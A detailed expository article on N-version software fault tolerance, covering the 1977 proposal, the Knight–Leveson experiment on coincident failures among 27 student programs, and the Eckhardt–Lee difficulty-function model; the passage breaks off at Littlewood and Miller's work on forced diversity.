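# N-version programming and the failures that independently written programs share, from student programmers to AI coding agents

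## Several programs and a vote, the idea up to 1985

N-version programming is a way of building software that can keep working despite a mistake in one of its programs. Several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all N versions on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed the method in 1977 and 1978, and engineers have since used related methods in railway signalling, nuclear plant protection and airliners. Its value depends on whether separately written programs fail independently, which software engineers debated through the 1980s. Researchers returned to the question in 2025 and 2026 for programs written by AI coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them write, run and correct code.

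A specification is a document that states what a program must do, and each program written to it is a version. A fault is a mistake in a version's code or design, such as a wrong variable name or a forgotten case. A failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if no input reaches it. To detect failures, testers need an oracle, a trusted program or procedure that decides whether an output is right.

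The idea of voting came from hardware. Engineers had long protected computers by running three identical circuits side by side and taking the majority's output. This works because circuits wear out or break at random, and two seldom break at the same moment. Programs do not wear out, but copying a program also copies its dormant faults, as Avizienis (1990) noted in *Software Fault Tolerance*. Three copies of a faulty program will therefore give the same wrong answer, and the voter will pass it on. Comparing the copies does not help to find the fault either, because they never disagree, as Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues (1984) pointed out in *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology*, a survey for NASA. Hardware has the same weakness when the fault is in the design. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention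 an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration disrupted all three parts of a triplicated system. Engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause a common-mode failure.

The remedy is to make the programs different. Avizienis traces this idea to 1834, when the science writer Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to separate "computers" (then people who did sums for a living) and said the check was even stronger if they used different methods. In 1837 Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, wrote something similar about two sets of punched cards.

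### What a vote is worth

Suppose that three versions each fail with probability p on a randomly drawn input, and that their failures are independent, meaning that knowing one version has failed on an input does not change the probability that another has failed on it. The vote can go wrong in two ways.

- Exactly two versions fail. The surviving version can be any of the three, so the probability is 3 × p² × (1 − p), or 3p² − 3p³.
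- All three fail, with probability p³.

These add up to a system failure probability of 3p² − 2p³. The sum includes every case in which two or more versions fail, even if their wrong answers differ, because then no correct majority exists.

For p = 0.001 the result is 0.000002998, or about 3 failures in a million inputs, where a single version would have about 1,000. The benefit shrinks quickly as the programs get worse:

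| Failure probability of one version | Failure probability of the vote, under independence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | about 330 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | about 34 times |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | about 3.6 times |
| 0.27 | 0.18 | about 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

Above one half, voting makes matters worse.

This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and even a small departure from independence can make it badly wrong. If each version's failure probability p stays at 0.001, but all three versions fail on the same one input in 10,000, the vote fails at least 100 times in a million, more than thirty times the predicted rate. A failure of two or more versions on the same input is called a coincident failure, and even rare coincident failures can make the vote much less reliable than predicted.

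### The proposal of 1977 and 1978

Research at UCLA began in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming". In *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Knight (1986) describes the aim as finding out whether majority voting, which dealt well with physical faults in hardware, would also work for design faults. A group at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne was already working on a rival scheme, the recovery block, in which the computer runs one program, applies an acceptance test to its output and runs a second program only if the first fails. Unlike a voter, which only has to compare outputs, this scheme needs a new acceptance test for every application.

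Two correct programs may round a number differently, so the designers must decide how far apart two outputs can be and still count as agreeing. They must also decide when the programs stop to compare results and what format those results take. All this goes into the specification that every team receives. Slivinski and colleagues recognized that an error in a common specification will turn up in every version, and that each prescribed comparison point takes away some of the programmers' freedom to do things their own way.

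Chen and Avizienis called versions "independent" if they came from individuals or groups who did not interact over the programming, and who used different algorithms, languages and tools wherever practical. Avizienis conjectured that this separation would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. He later listed ways a fault might spread from one team to another, including casual conversation, e-mail, a misleading manual and a faulty compiler that both teams used. Keeping the teams apart and giving them different tools prevents this, but the teams are still solving the same problem. This worried Knight and Leveson, who suspected that people working alone on a hard intellectual task still tend to make the same mistakes, for instance at boundary conditions.

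The conjecture has a weak reading and a strong one, and the literature of the time mixed the two. On the weak reading, similar errors in two versions will be rare. On the strong reading, versions fail independently. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this a much stronger assumption, under which the probability of two versions failing together is just the product of their separate failure probabilities. That claim is specific enough to be tested and shown wrong. The awkward inputs in the example above, one in 10,000, are rare enough to satisfy the weak reading but still violate the strong one. In 1985 Avizienis wrote both that similar errors would have a "low probability" and that errors in the versions' results were, by hypothesis, uncorrelated. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, objected that nobody can test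 a "low probability" with no number attached.

### The promised savings

Writing a program three times costs more than writing it once, so the advocates looked for savings elsewhere. In 1984 Avizienis suggested combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation (the checking that normally takes up a large part of the budget for critical software), which might cut costs while raising reliability. As the table shows, a customer who needs a program that fails no more than 3 times in 10,000 could instead buy three programs that each fail once in a hundred, if their failures were independent. Avizienis and his student John Kelly went further that year, according to Knight and Leveson, suggesting that elaborate development environments would be unnecessary and that hobbyist programmers could supply the software by mail order.

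The other saving was in the oracle, the means of working out the right answer for each test input. Doing this for thousands of inputs is slow and expensive, particularly for software that controls machinery in real time. The argument was that testers with two versions could skip this work by running both on a very large number of inputs, accepting the output whenever the versions agreed, and investigating only the disagreements. This does find faults present in only one version. But if both versions give the same wrong answer, the testers see agreement and move on, and a vote cannot mask that fault later. Both testing and service would therefore rely on the assumption that the versions do not give the same wrong answer.

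Practitioners were divided. Several firms told Slivinski and colleagues that they had found faults by comparing two programs, and Westinghouse found faults this way while developing train protection for the São Paulo metro. Ray Gilbert of Atomic Energy of Canada, whose regulators required dissimilar programs for reactor shutdown, doubted that anyone would use them unless required to. He thought it better to write one version, keep it as simple as possible and test it thoroughly than to count on different people to program differently.

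### The first trials

Chen and Avizienis tried the method in graduate seminars at UCLA. In 1976 the assignment was a small text editor, and all but two of the 27 resulting programs contained design faults. The 1977 assignment was a program to compute changing temperatures at points in a region of a plane, and the researchers gave each team one of three algorithms to use. They kept the best four of the 16 student programs and added three of their own. They grouped these seven versions into 12 combinations of three and ran each combination on 32 inputs, for 384 cases in all. Slivinski and colleagues report that in 290 cases no version was wrong, in 71 one was wrong, in 18 two were wrong, and in 5 all three were wrong.

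The vote therefore corrected an error in 71 cases and failed in 23, or 6% of the 384. Single versions gave 122 wrong results out of 1,152, a rate of 0.106. (Knight and Leveson later gave the three-version failure rate as 0.10, which is closer to this single-version rate.) If versions failed independently at a rate of 0.106, the vote would fail in about 12 of 384 cases on average, and all three versions would be wrong in fewer than one. The vote actually failed in 23 cases, and all three versions were wrong in 5 of them. This suggests that the failures were not independent but does not establish it, because the 12 combinations drew on the same seven programs and the same 32 inputs, so one coincidence could be counted several times.

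Kelly and Avizienis ran a larger trial in the early 1980s, with a program for scheduling airport traffic. This time they varied the specification, writing it in English, in a semi-formal design language called PDL, and in OBJ, a formal language based on algebra. Programmers produced 18 versions. The worst version was right on 35% of the 100 test inputs and the best on 95%. Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 27% for a single version and 20% for three versions voting. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults.

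Slivinski and colleagues, whose technical reviewers included Kelly, present the same trial much more favourably. In their account, two bad versions outvoted a good one in 2.4% of cases, all three were wrong in 0.1%, and two good versions outvoted a bad one in 27.1%. They report the conclusion that reliability improved substantially. Their combined failure rate of 2.5% can hardly measure the same thing as the rate of 20%. If single versions failed 27% of the time, a group of three contained an average of 0.81 failing versions per input. The cases that Slivinski and colleagues list account for only 0.32, so many failures must be missing. Perhaps they left out cases in which the failing versions disagreed with one another or produced nothing, so that no wrong answer won the vote. Knight and Leveson count those cases as system failures, which is surely right for a system that has to keep running.

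Even the figure of 0.20 gives little evidence about whether the programs failed independently. With p = 0.27, the voting formula gives 0.18. Programs this poor will often fail together by chance, and with only 100 inputs the gap between the two figures is far too small to distinguish chance from a shared cause.

### One author or two for the specification

Kelly used three specifications so that a single faulty document would not mislead every programmer, but one person wrote all three. Knight and Leveson called the specifications' independence "syntactic only", because if the author had misunderstood how an airport schedules its traffic, the same mistake would have gone into the English, PDL and OBJ versions.

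Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues (1981) at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach in *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software*. They worked on a pilot program with features typical of the protection software in a nuclear power plant. They had two sets of formal specifications developed independently, then compared them by symbolic execution, which traces a description using symbols in place of particular numbers, so that one trace covers many inputs. They moved on to two designs, two programs and testing only after this comparison. A disagreement between the two specifications exposed a mistake while it was still easy to fix, before any programmer had built on it. The comparison could not expose a requirement that both specifications had got wrong in the same way.

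Bishop reviewed the early experiments and found that a significant share of the faults were similar from version to version, and that the specification was their main cause. In KFK, a reactor-shutdown trial with three versions in three languages, only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. After acceptance testing 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the specification faults. Bishop was still unsure whether it was worth routinely using several specifications, since they may not describe the same program.

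### Why none of this tested independence

By 1984, Slivinski and colleagues judged fault-tolerant software, including N-version programming, ready for use outside the laboratory. Airbus already had an airliner in service with two separately written programs in its slat and flap controls. Knight was more skeptical two years later, writing that the first experiments had shown the method was feasible but had not conclusively shown a gain in reliability under controlled conditions.

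Some of the trials could not have revealed dependence. Ramamoorthy's group and the team that ran an early two-program trial at the Halden reactor in Norway counted an output as correct whenever the two versions agreed, so they would have missed an identical wrong answer from both. The UCLA researchers observed common errors, but they had not designed their trials to compare the number of coincident failures with the number expected by chance. They used few inputs, and Kelly's were not a random sample of those expected in use; Knight and Leveson thought he might have chosen them to test difficult cases. Chen and Avizienis also wrote three of Chen's seven versions themselves, so two versions might have shared a fault for that reason alone.

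Another obstacle was that voting is of most interest for software that is already good, and good software seldom fails. A version with a failure probability of 0.001 will probably get through 100 test inputs without failing. If three such versions failed independently, a majority would fail on only about three inputs in a million. To learn whether the true number is three or three hundred, an experimenter needs many reliable versions, an oracle that does not rely on the versions agreeing, and about a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson set out to assemble all of these in 1984.

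## The Knight–Leveson experiment, 1984 to 1990

John Knight taught at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. They gave one specification to students in their graduate and senior computer science classes and received 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Between May and September 1984 they ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, using 15 computers at Virginia and at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their main goal was to test rigorously whether the programs failed independently, and they based the other design choices on that goal.

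### The launch interceptor problem

The students wrote versions of a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and parameters such as lengths, areas and radii, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute (RTI) in North Carolina had already used it in a trial with three versions. RTI's specification had proved ambiguous in places, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to their students.

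The program first works out whether each of 15 geometric conditions holds. Five of them give an idea of the rest:

- Condition 1 holds if two consecutive points lie farther apart than a given length.
- Condition 2 holds if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius.
- Condition 3 holds if three consecutive points make an angle, measured at the second point, that differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount.
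- Condition 4 holds if three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area.
- Condition 7 holds if, in a run of consecutive points, at least one lies farther than a given distance from the line joining the first and last.

Most of the other conditions apply the same kinds of test to points that are not consecutive in the list. A routine for computing angles or areas can therefore serve several conditions, and a mistake in it can cause errors in all of them.

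The program then combines the conditions in pairs, following a 15-by-15 table in the input. If condition 1 is false and condition 2 is true, an "and" in the table gives false and an "or" gives true. A pair marked as unused gives true. The results fill a second 15-by-15 table. The input also marks which conditions matter for the decision, and the program gives the launch signal only if every entry in the second table's rows for those conditions is true.

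Knight and Leveson compared all 225 entries of the second table, the 15 row results and the launch decision, 241 values in all. A version failed on an input if any of these values was wrong or if the program stopped with an error, such as taking the square root of a negative number. An operator would care only about the launch decision, but a version could get that right and still count as failing. The failure rates below therefore cover the whole calculation, and the rate of wrong launch decisions may have been lower.

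### The students and their instructions

Of the 26 programmers who returned a questionnaire, 14 were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Most had little experience outside their courses, though two had programmed for more than five years. On average they logged about 48 hours of reading, design and debugging. Their programs, all in Pascal, were 327 to 1,004 lines long.

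The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another, but did not restrict what they read. Knight and Leveson expected them to look up the geometry in textbooks and perhaps ask mathematicians. They saw no reason to forbid this, since two companies working separately might also use the same textbook. The students and instructors exchanged questions and answers about the specification by e-mail, because a casual spoken reply might have given one student a hint that the others lacked. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, every student received the answer.

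Rounding had caused trouble in RTI's trial, because tiny differences could put two correct programs on opposite sides of a threshold. Knight and Leveson gave every student a ready-made function that compares two numbers to six significant digits, and required them to use it for all such comparisons. This reduced the problem, but in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), Douglas Hoover and Daryl McCullough of ORA, a software verification firm, still doubted that every borderline disagreement was a real fault.

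Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each version because a single set would have tended to remove the shared faults they wanted to count.

An acceptance test of this size removes poor programs but leaves plenty of faults in decent ones. If the acceptance inputs resembled the later ones, a version that fails on 7 inputs in 10,000 would pass about 87% of the time, and even one that fails on 1 in 100 would pass about 13% of the time.

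### A million inputs

The oracle was a 28th program, which Knight and Leveson called the gold program. RTI had written it in Fortran and run it on several million test cases. Knight and Leveson had it rewritten in Pascal, and a group at Virginia reviewed the translation step by step. The gold program could still have contained a fault. If all 27 versions shared that fault, nobody would have noticed, but the true number of common failures would then be higher than reported. A fault in the gold program alone would have made all 27 versions disagree with it, but on every input at least 19 agreed with it.

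The random inputs followed a pattern that Boeing engineers considered realistic for this application. Each coordinate lay between −40 and 40, rounded to the nearest tenth (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). Knight and Leveson regarded each input as an unusual event on the radar screen. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million inputs represent about twenty years of service.

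The programs were very good by the standards of the earlier trials. Of the 27, six never failed and another 17 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of inputs. In the original data, 21 versions failed at least once, not the 24 given in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). The students' estimates of how often their programs would be right ranged from 75% to 100%, and most programs did better than the students expected.

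Two or more of the 27 versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, and three or more failed on the other 704, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so the data do not support the idea that students made the same mistakes because they had attended the same lectures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two versions had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions failed on all 71.

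Differences in experience did not prevent shared failures either. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a Virginia student who had never programmed professionally.

### The test of independence

Some coincident failures will happen even if the versions fail independently, so Knight and Leveson had to work out how many to expect. They estimated each version's failure probability by dividing its failures by one million, the number of tests. Version 22, for example, has p₂₂ = 0.009656, and a version that never failed has p = 0. The rest of the calculation takes four steps. The paper gives the formulas but not the intermediate values, which can be calculated from its table of failures.

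1. The probability that no version fails on a random input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇). This comes to 0.981165.
2. The probability that exactly one fails is P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]. Each term replaces one version's chance of succeeding with its chance of failing. The total is 0.018708.
3. Whatever remains is the probability that two or more fail: 1 − P₀ − P₁ = 0.000127. In a million inputs, independence therefore predicts about 127 coincident failures.
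4. The actual count would vary around 127 by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.000127 × (1 − 0.000127), or about 11.3. The statistic z measures how many standard deviations separate the observed count from the expected one: z = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3, or about 100.

Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51. If the versions failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time, so they rejected the independence model at the 99% level. That level greatly understates the strength of the result, which is about 100 standard deviations above what the model predicts.

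The model Knight and Leveson rejected assumes that each version has a fixed probability of failing on a randomly drawn input and that the versions fail independently. Because they had drawn the inputs at random, the independence assumption had to be the false one.

Coincident failures were about ten times as common as they would have been if the versions had failed independently. This ratio is a better guide to the size of the effect than z, because with this many inputs even a 25% excess of coincident failures would have exceeded the 2.33 threshold. The gap was much wider for three or more versions failing on the same input, which happened 704 times, while independence predicts less than one case in the million inputs.

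The excess of joint failures came largely from particular groups of versions that kept failing on the same inputs. The test does not imply that every pair of versions was strongly dependent. Versions 22 and 6, for example, failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 expected by chance.

### What a vote of three was worth

For someone building a system, the useful number is how often a vote fails. Any three of the 27 versions could form a voting system, which gives 2,925 possible trios. An input defeats a trio if at least two of its members fail on it. When two versions fail on an input, 25 trios contain both of them, one for each possible third member. When eight fail, 588 trios contain at least two of the eight. Counting this way for every input with a coincident failure gives the following:

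| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs | Trios defeated by each such input | Share of all vote failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 25 | 13% |
| 3 | 343 | 73 | 23% |
| 4 | 242 | 142 | 32% |
| 5 | 73 | 230 | 16% |
| 6 | 32 | 335 | 10% |
| 7 | 12 | 455 | 5% |
| 8 | 2 | 588 | 1% |

Nearly two thirds of the vote failures came from just 361 inputs, the ones on which four or more versions failed.

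Averaged over all trios, the vote failed on about 37 inputs in a million. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later rounded the average failure rates to 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions voting, an improvement of about 17 times. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated a 19-fold improvement from the unrounded rates, 0.00069833 and 0.00003667.

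If the versions had failed independently, a trio of average versions would have failed with probability 3 × 0.0007², or about 1.5 times in a million, which is almost 500 times less often than a single version. The real trios failed about 25 times as often as that. Independent versions could each have failed five times as often as these did and still matched the real trios. This undercuts the hope of building a very reliable system from cheap, lightly tested programs, because the savings depended on voting reducing failures as much as it would with independent versions.

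The seventeenfold improvement from voting was substantial, but part of it came from a single bad program, version 22. Two or more versions failed together on only 1,255 inputs, so at least 8,401 of version 22's 9,656 failures happened when every other version was right, and a vote corrects those. When Littlewood and colleagues left out version 22, the average failure rate of a single version fell by half, to 0.00035, but the vote's failure rate fell only from 0.000037 to 0.000032, so the improvement from voting dropped from 19 times to 11.

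Eight of the 27 versions, used alone, failed less often than the average trio. But a buyer without a million-input test and a gold program could not have known which eight.

### The faults behind the failures

After the million runs, Susan Brilliant, who had worked on the testing at Virginia, joined Knight and Leveson in tracing the failures back to the code. They found 45 faults, counting a mistake twice if a programmer had made it in two similar conditions. The number of faults in a version was a poor guide to its reliability. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times.

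Some faults were everyday slips. One programmer forgot to assign a result on one path through a function, which then returned whatever was in memory; this caused 607 failures. Another, passing the coordinates of three points to a function, typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]` for the second point. Surprisingly, that program was still right more than 99% of the time, failing on only 1,297 inputs.

The faults that several programmers shared were harder to see. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at the second point. For example, the points A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (3, 0) are in line. If they are listed in the order B, A, C, the program measures the angle at A, which is 180 degrees because B and C lie on opposite sides of A. If they are listed in the order A, B, C, it measures the angle at B, which is zero because A and C lie on the same side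 of B. More than one student checked only for 180 degrees.

The consequences depend on what the program does next. Suppose it has to check whether the three points fit inside a circle of radius 2, as in condition 2. They do, because the outer two are 3 apart, so a circle of radius 1.5 contains all three. But a program that treats the points as a triangle may try to compute the circle through all three corners, which does not exist because the points lie on a line. The program may then divide by zero, or get an enormous radius and report that the points do not fit.

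This oversight caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, because the surrounding algorithms differed. The first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. If the two sets of failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than 0.01 inputs.

Versions that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. Measured in radians, an angle 0.0005 radians short of 180 degrees differs from it in the fifth significant digit. Their cosines differ by about one part in eight million, too little for a six-digit comparison to detect reliably. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs,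 which is still far more than chance would give.

The opposite case puzzled the investigators more. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found programs that failed on the same inputs although their programmers had made apparently different mistakes. Knight and Leveson recalled that some of these faults were in completely unrelated parts of the programs. The explanation lay in what each program was computing for a given input, which comparing the faulty lines did not reveal. Some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the calculation at once.

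Knight and Leveson rounded the coordinates to the nearest tenth, so two radar echoes could fall on exactly the same spot. If the first two of three points coincide, there is no angle at the second, and under the specification such points do not satisfy condition 3. A programmer who overlooks this rule will get condition 3 wrong. Another programmer may remember the rule but calculate the triangle's area for condition 4 from two sides and the angle between them. ORA pointed out that this formula breaks down when points coincide, because the angle it needs does not exist. The same pair of echoes can therefore make both programs fail, even though one programmer misread the specification and the other chose a bad formula in a different routine.

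The effect of faults on voting therefore depends on the inputs for which each fault causes a failure. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, took the same approach to a later NASA experiment. They checked whether two errors caused failures on significantly overlapping sets of inputs, even if the programmers shared no misconception.

Paul Ammann and Knight drew some of these sets for the launch interceptor programs. They held an input fixed except for two coordinates, varied those two over a fine grid, and marked each grid point where the program gave a wrong answer. The failing points formed patches with no correct answers inside them. The patches varied widely in size. A grid spacing of 0.2 was enough to show the patch for one fault, but another fault needed a spacing of 0.000001. A tester could try values very close to a patch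 that small without detecting it.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson considered several reasons for this, including that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were strikingly similar. Testing may also change the mix of faults. A compiler or a few test runs will catch many individual slips, but a misconception that several people share may survive because the person writing the tests shares it too. Shared mistakes could then make up a large part of the remaining faults even if most of the mistakes programmers make are not shared. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because Knight and Leveson analysed only the faults left after debugging and acceptance testing.

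They did reject a third explanation, that the specification had misled everyone. The specification had been through RTI's trial and their own revision, and they judged that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or gap in it. Forgetting the zero angle fits that judgment well, because it is an error in geometry. The case is weaker for borderline inputs, because ORA found that the specification did not deal properly with points that nearly coincide, where a tiny change in position can completely change the required answer.

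### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson's one firm conclusion was that the versions written for this problem did not fail independently. They stressed that the finding depended on the application and might not extend to other programs. Their versions were small, and large systems have many faults in the connections between components, which an experiment of this kind cannot reveal. They asked for further experiments.

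Knight and Leveson's practical advice appears in two versions. In one text of the 1986 paper, they suggest delaying the use of N-version programming in systems where lives are at stake until more evidence is available. In the version they quoted in their later reply, this applies only if the system's reliability analysis assumed independent failures. The second version follows more directly from the data, since the experiment measured how wrong that assumption was and did not compare N-version programming with other ways of spending the money.

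Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming fails or that nobody should use it, though they later said it would not be their first choice. Critics soon attributed broader claims to them and blamed the result on how the students had worked. The fault analysis gave Brilliant and colleagues some reason to doubt that explanation. If certain inputs are difficult for anyone who tries to solve the problem, minor changes in the development environment will do little to prevent coincident failures. They inferred this from the faults they had found, and did not test it by having students repeat the work under different conditions.

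Knight and Leveson also suggested that a voting system might still reach the required reliability with more versions, provided that engineers calculated that reliability with a model that allows for coincident failures. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee at NASA's Langley Research Center had published such a model in January 1985.

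## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs, the models of 1985 and 1989

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) started from the observation that programmers are more likely to make mistakes on some inputs than on others. They proved that this alone makes separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which can fail together more or less often than they would if their failures were independent.

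### The difficulty function

Before a project starts, nobody knows exactly which program it will produce, because that depends on who joins the team, what they overlook and which mistakes their tests happen to catch. Eckhardt and Lee therefore treated writing a version as a random draw from all the programs the project might have produced. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn this way fails on x.

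Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate the difficulty of an input with a project that could produce only four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If only the second and third programs fail on an input, its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the probability that the project produces a program that fails on it. Each program either fails on the input or does not, so the 0.6 describes how the team develops programs, and a change of staff, language or testing could alter it.

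### Two versions and one random input

The simplest redundant system has two versions and no vote. In a reactor protection system, for example, either of two channels (a channel is a complete path from input to output) can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives the probability of this in three steps:

1. On a given input x, one version fails with probability θ(x). Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives the failure probability of a single version, E[θ].
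2. A second team writes its version separately. On a given input x, the first version's failure says nothing about the second version, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Averaging this over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so the probability that both versions fail is **E[θ]² + Var(θ)**.

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the variance is the amount by which that prediction is too low. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

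Versions can fail independently on each input and still be dependent overall. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second, so each lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but because they share the condition, both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 they would have if they were independent overall.

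With software the gap can be far larger. Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on all the others.

- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 inputs.
- Both versions fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 inputs.
- Independence predicts 0.001², or once in a million inputs.

Suppose two versions fail only on a hard 1% of inputs, and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on any of those. On a randomly chosen input, the second version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the first version fails on that input, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the second version's chance of failing rises to 1 in 10.

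Better programmers would not close this gap. If θ on the hard inputs fell from 0.1 to 0.05, one version would fail once in 2,000 inputs and a pair would fail together once in 40,000, still a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee warned that a low θ is not a sign of independence, because independence depends on how much θ varies from input to input.

Littlewood and Miller noticed that programs and inputs are interchangeable in this argument. A version that has failed on one random input is more likely than average to fail on the next, because it is probably one of the less reliable versions.

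### Hard inputs without confused programmers

The structure of a calculation can make failures coincide even if the programmers' mistakes have nothing in common. An input can therefore be "difficult" even if it doesn't confuse people the way coinciding radar echoes did in the launch interceptor problem. Bishop describes how this effect was discovered in PODS, a trial with three versions of a reactor protection program. Some pairs of faults caused coincident failures more often than independence would predict, and by strikingly similar factors, although the faults and their failure rates had little or nothing in common.

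The cause was an "or", which can hide both versions' faults on the same inputs. Suppose an output should be true if any of several conditions is true, and that this is so on 99% of inputs. Each of two versions has a fault that wrongly makes one condition true on a tenth of inputs, and the two faults are unrelated. On 99% of inputs the faults do no harm, because the output should be true anyway. On the remaining 1%, each version fails a tenth of the time and both fail together a hundredth of the time. Over all inputs, each version fails once in 1,000 and the pair once in 10,000, as in the example above.

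Bishop's general rule is that coincident failures through an "or" are about 1/P₀ times as common as independence predicts, where P₀ is the probability that the correct output is false. This factor does not depend on the quality of the programs. The launch interceptor specification contains many such combinations, and Bishop reports that they could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as common as under independence. This is another possible explanation for why faults in unrelated routines made launch interceptor programs fail together.

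### Votes, and when more versions make things worse

A vote among three versions fails on an input of difficulty θ with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is the earlier formula for independent versions with θ in place of p. In the example, this probability is 0.028 on the hard inputs and 0 on the rest. The vote fails overall with probability 0.01 × 0.028 = 0.00028, or about 280 times in a million, compared with about 3 times in a million if the versions failed independently.

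The vote is only about 3.6 times as reliable as a single version, because each program fails one time in ten on the inputs that cause failures. Three independent programs that each failed one time in ten would give the same improvement.

Adding versions still helps here, but slowly. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a made-up distribution in which θ never exceeds 0.1 and a single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Having five versions vote cut that rate by a factor of about a hundred, but would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

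On inputs where θ is above one half, a larger vote does harm. If 60% of the versions that might be written fail on an input, a single version is right 40% of the time, but a large group of versions will almost certainly contain a wrong majority. Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs, as before, and 0.6 on another 0.1%. The expected failures in a million inputs are then:

| Number of versions voting | On inputs with θ = 0.1 | On inputs with θ = 0.6 | Total |
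|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 280 | 648 | 928 |
| 5 | 85.6 | 682.6 | 768.2 |
| 7 | 27.3 | 710.2 | 737.5 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 733.4 | 742.3 |
| Very many | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Seven versions are the best choice in this case. Eckhardt and Lee found the same optimum in one of their examples, but in another, every added version made the system worse. They also proved that voting cannot increase the average failure probability if θ never exceeds one half on inputs that occur in use. Voting can still be worthwhile if θ exceeds one half on some inputs, provided those inputs are rare enough.

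Eckhardt and Lee thought θ was perhaps very unlikely to be high enough to make a vote worse than a single version. Knight and Leveson's data show no sign of this, since at most eight of their 27 versions failed on any one input. But a mistake in the specification could easily push θ above one half.

### Two ways of developing programs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same way, so θ is the same for all teams. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption. Their model covers forced diversity, in which a manager requires the versions to differ in some respect, such as the programming language or testing method.

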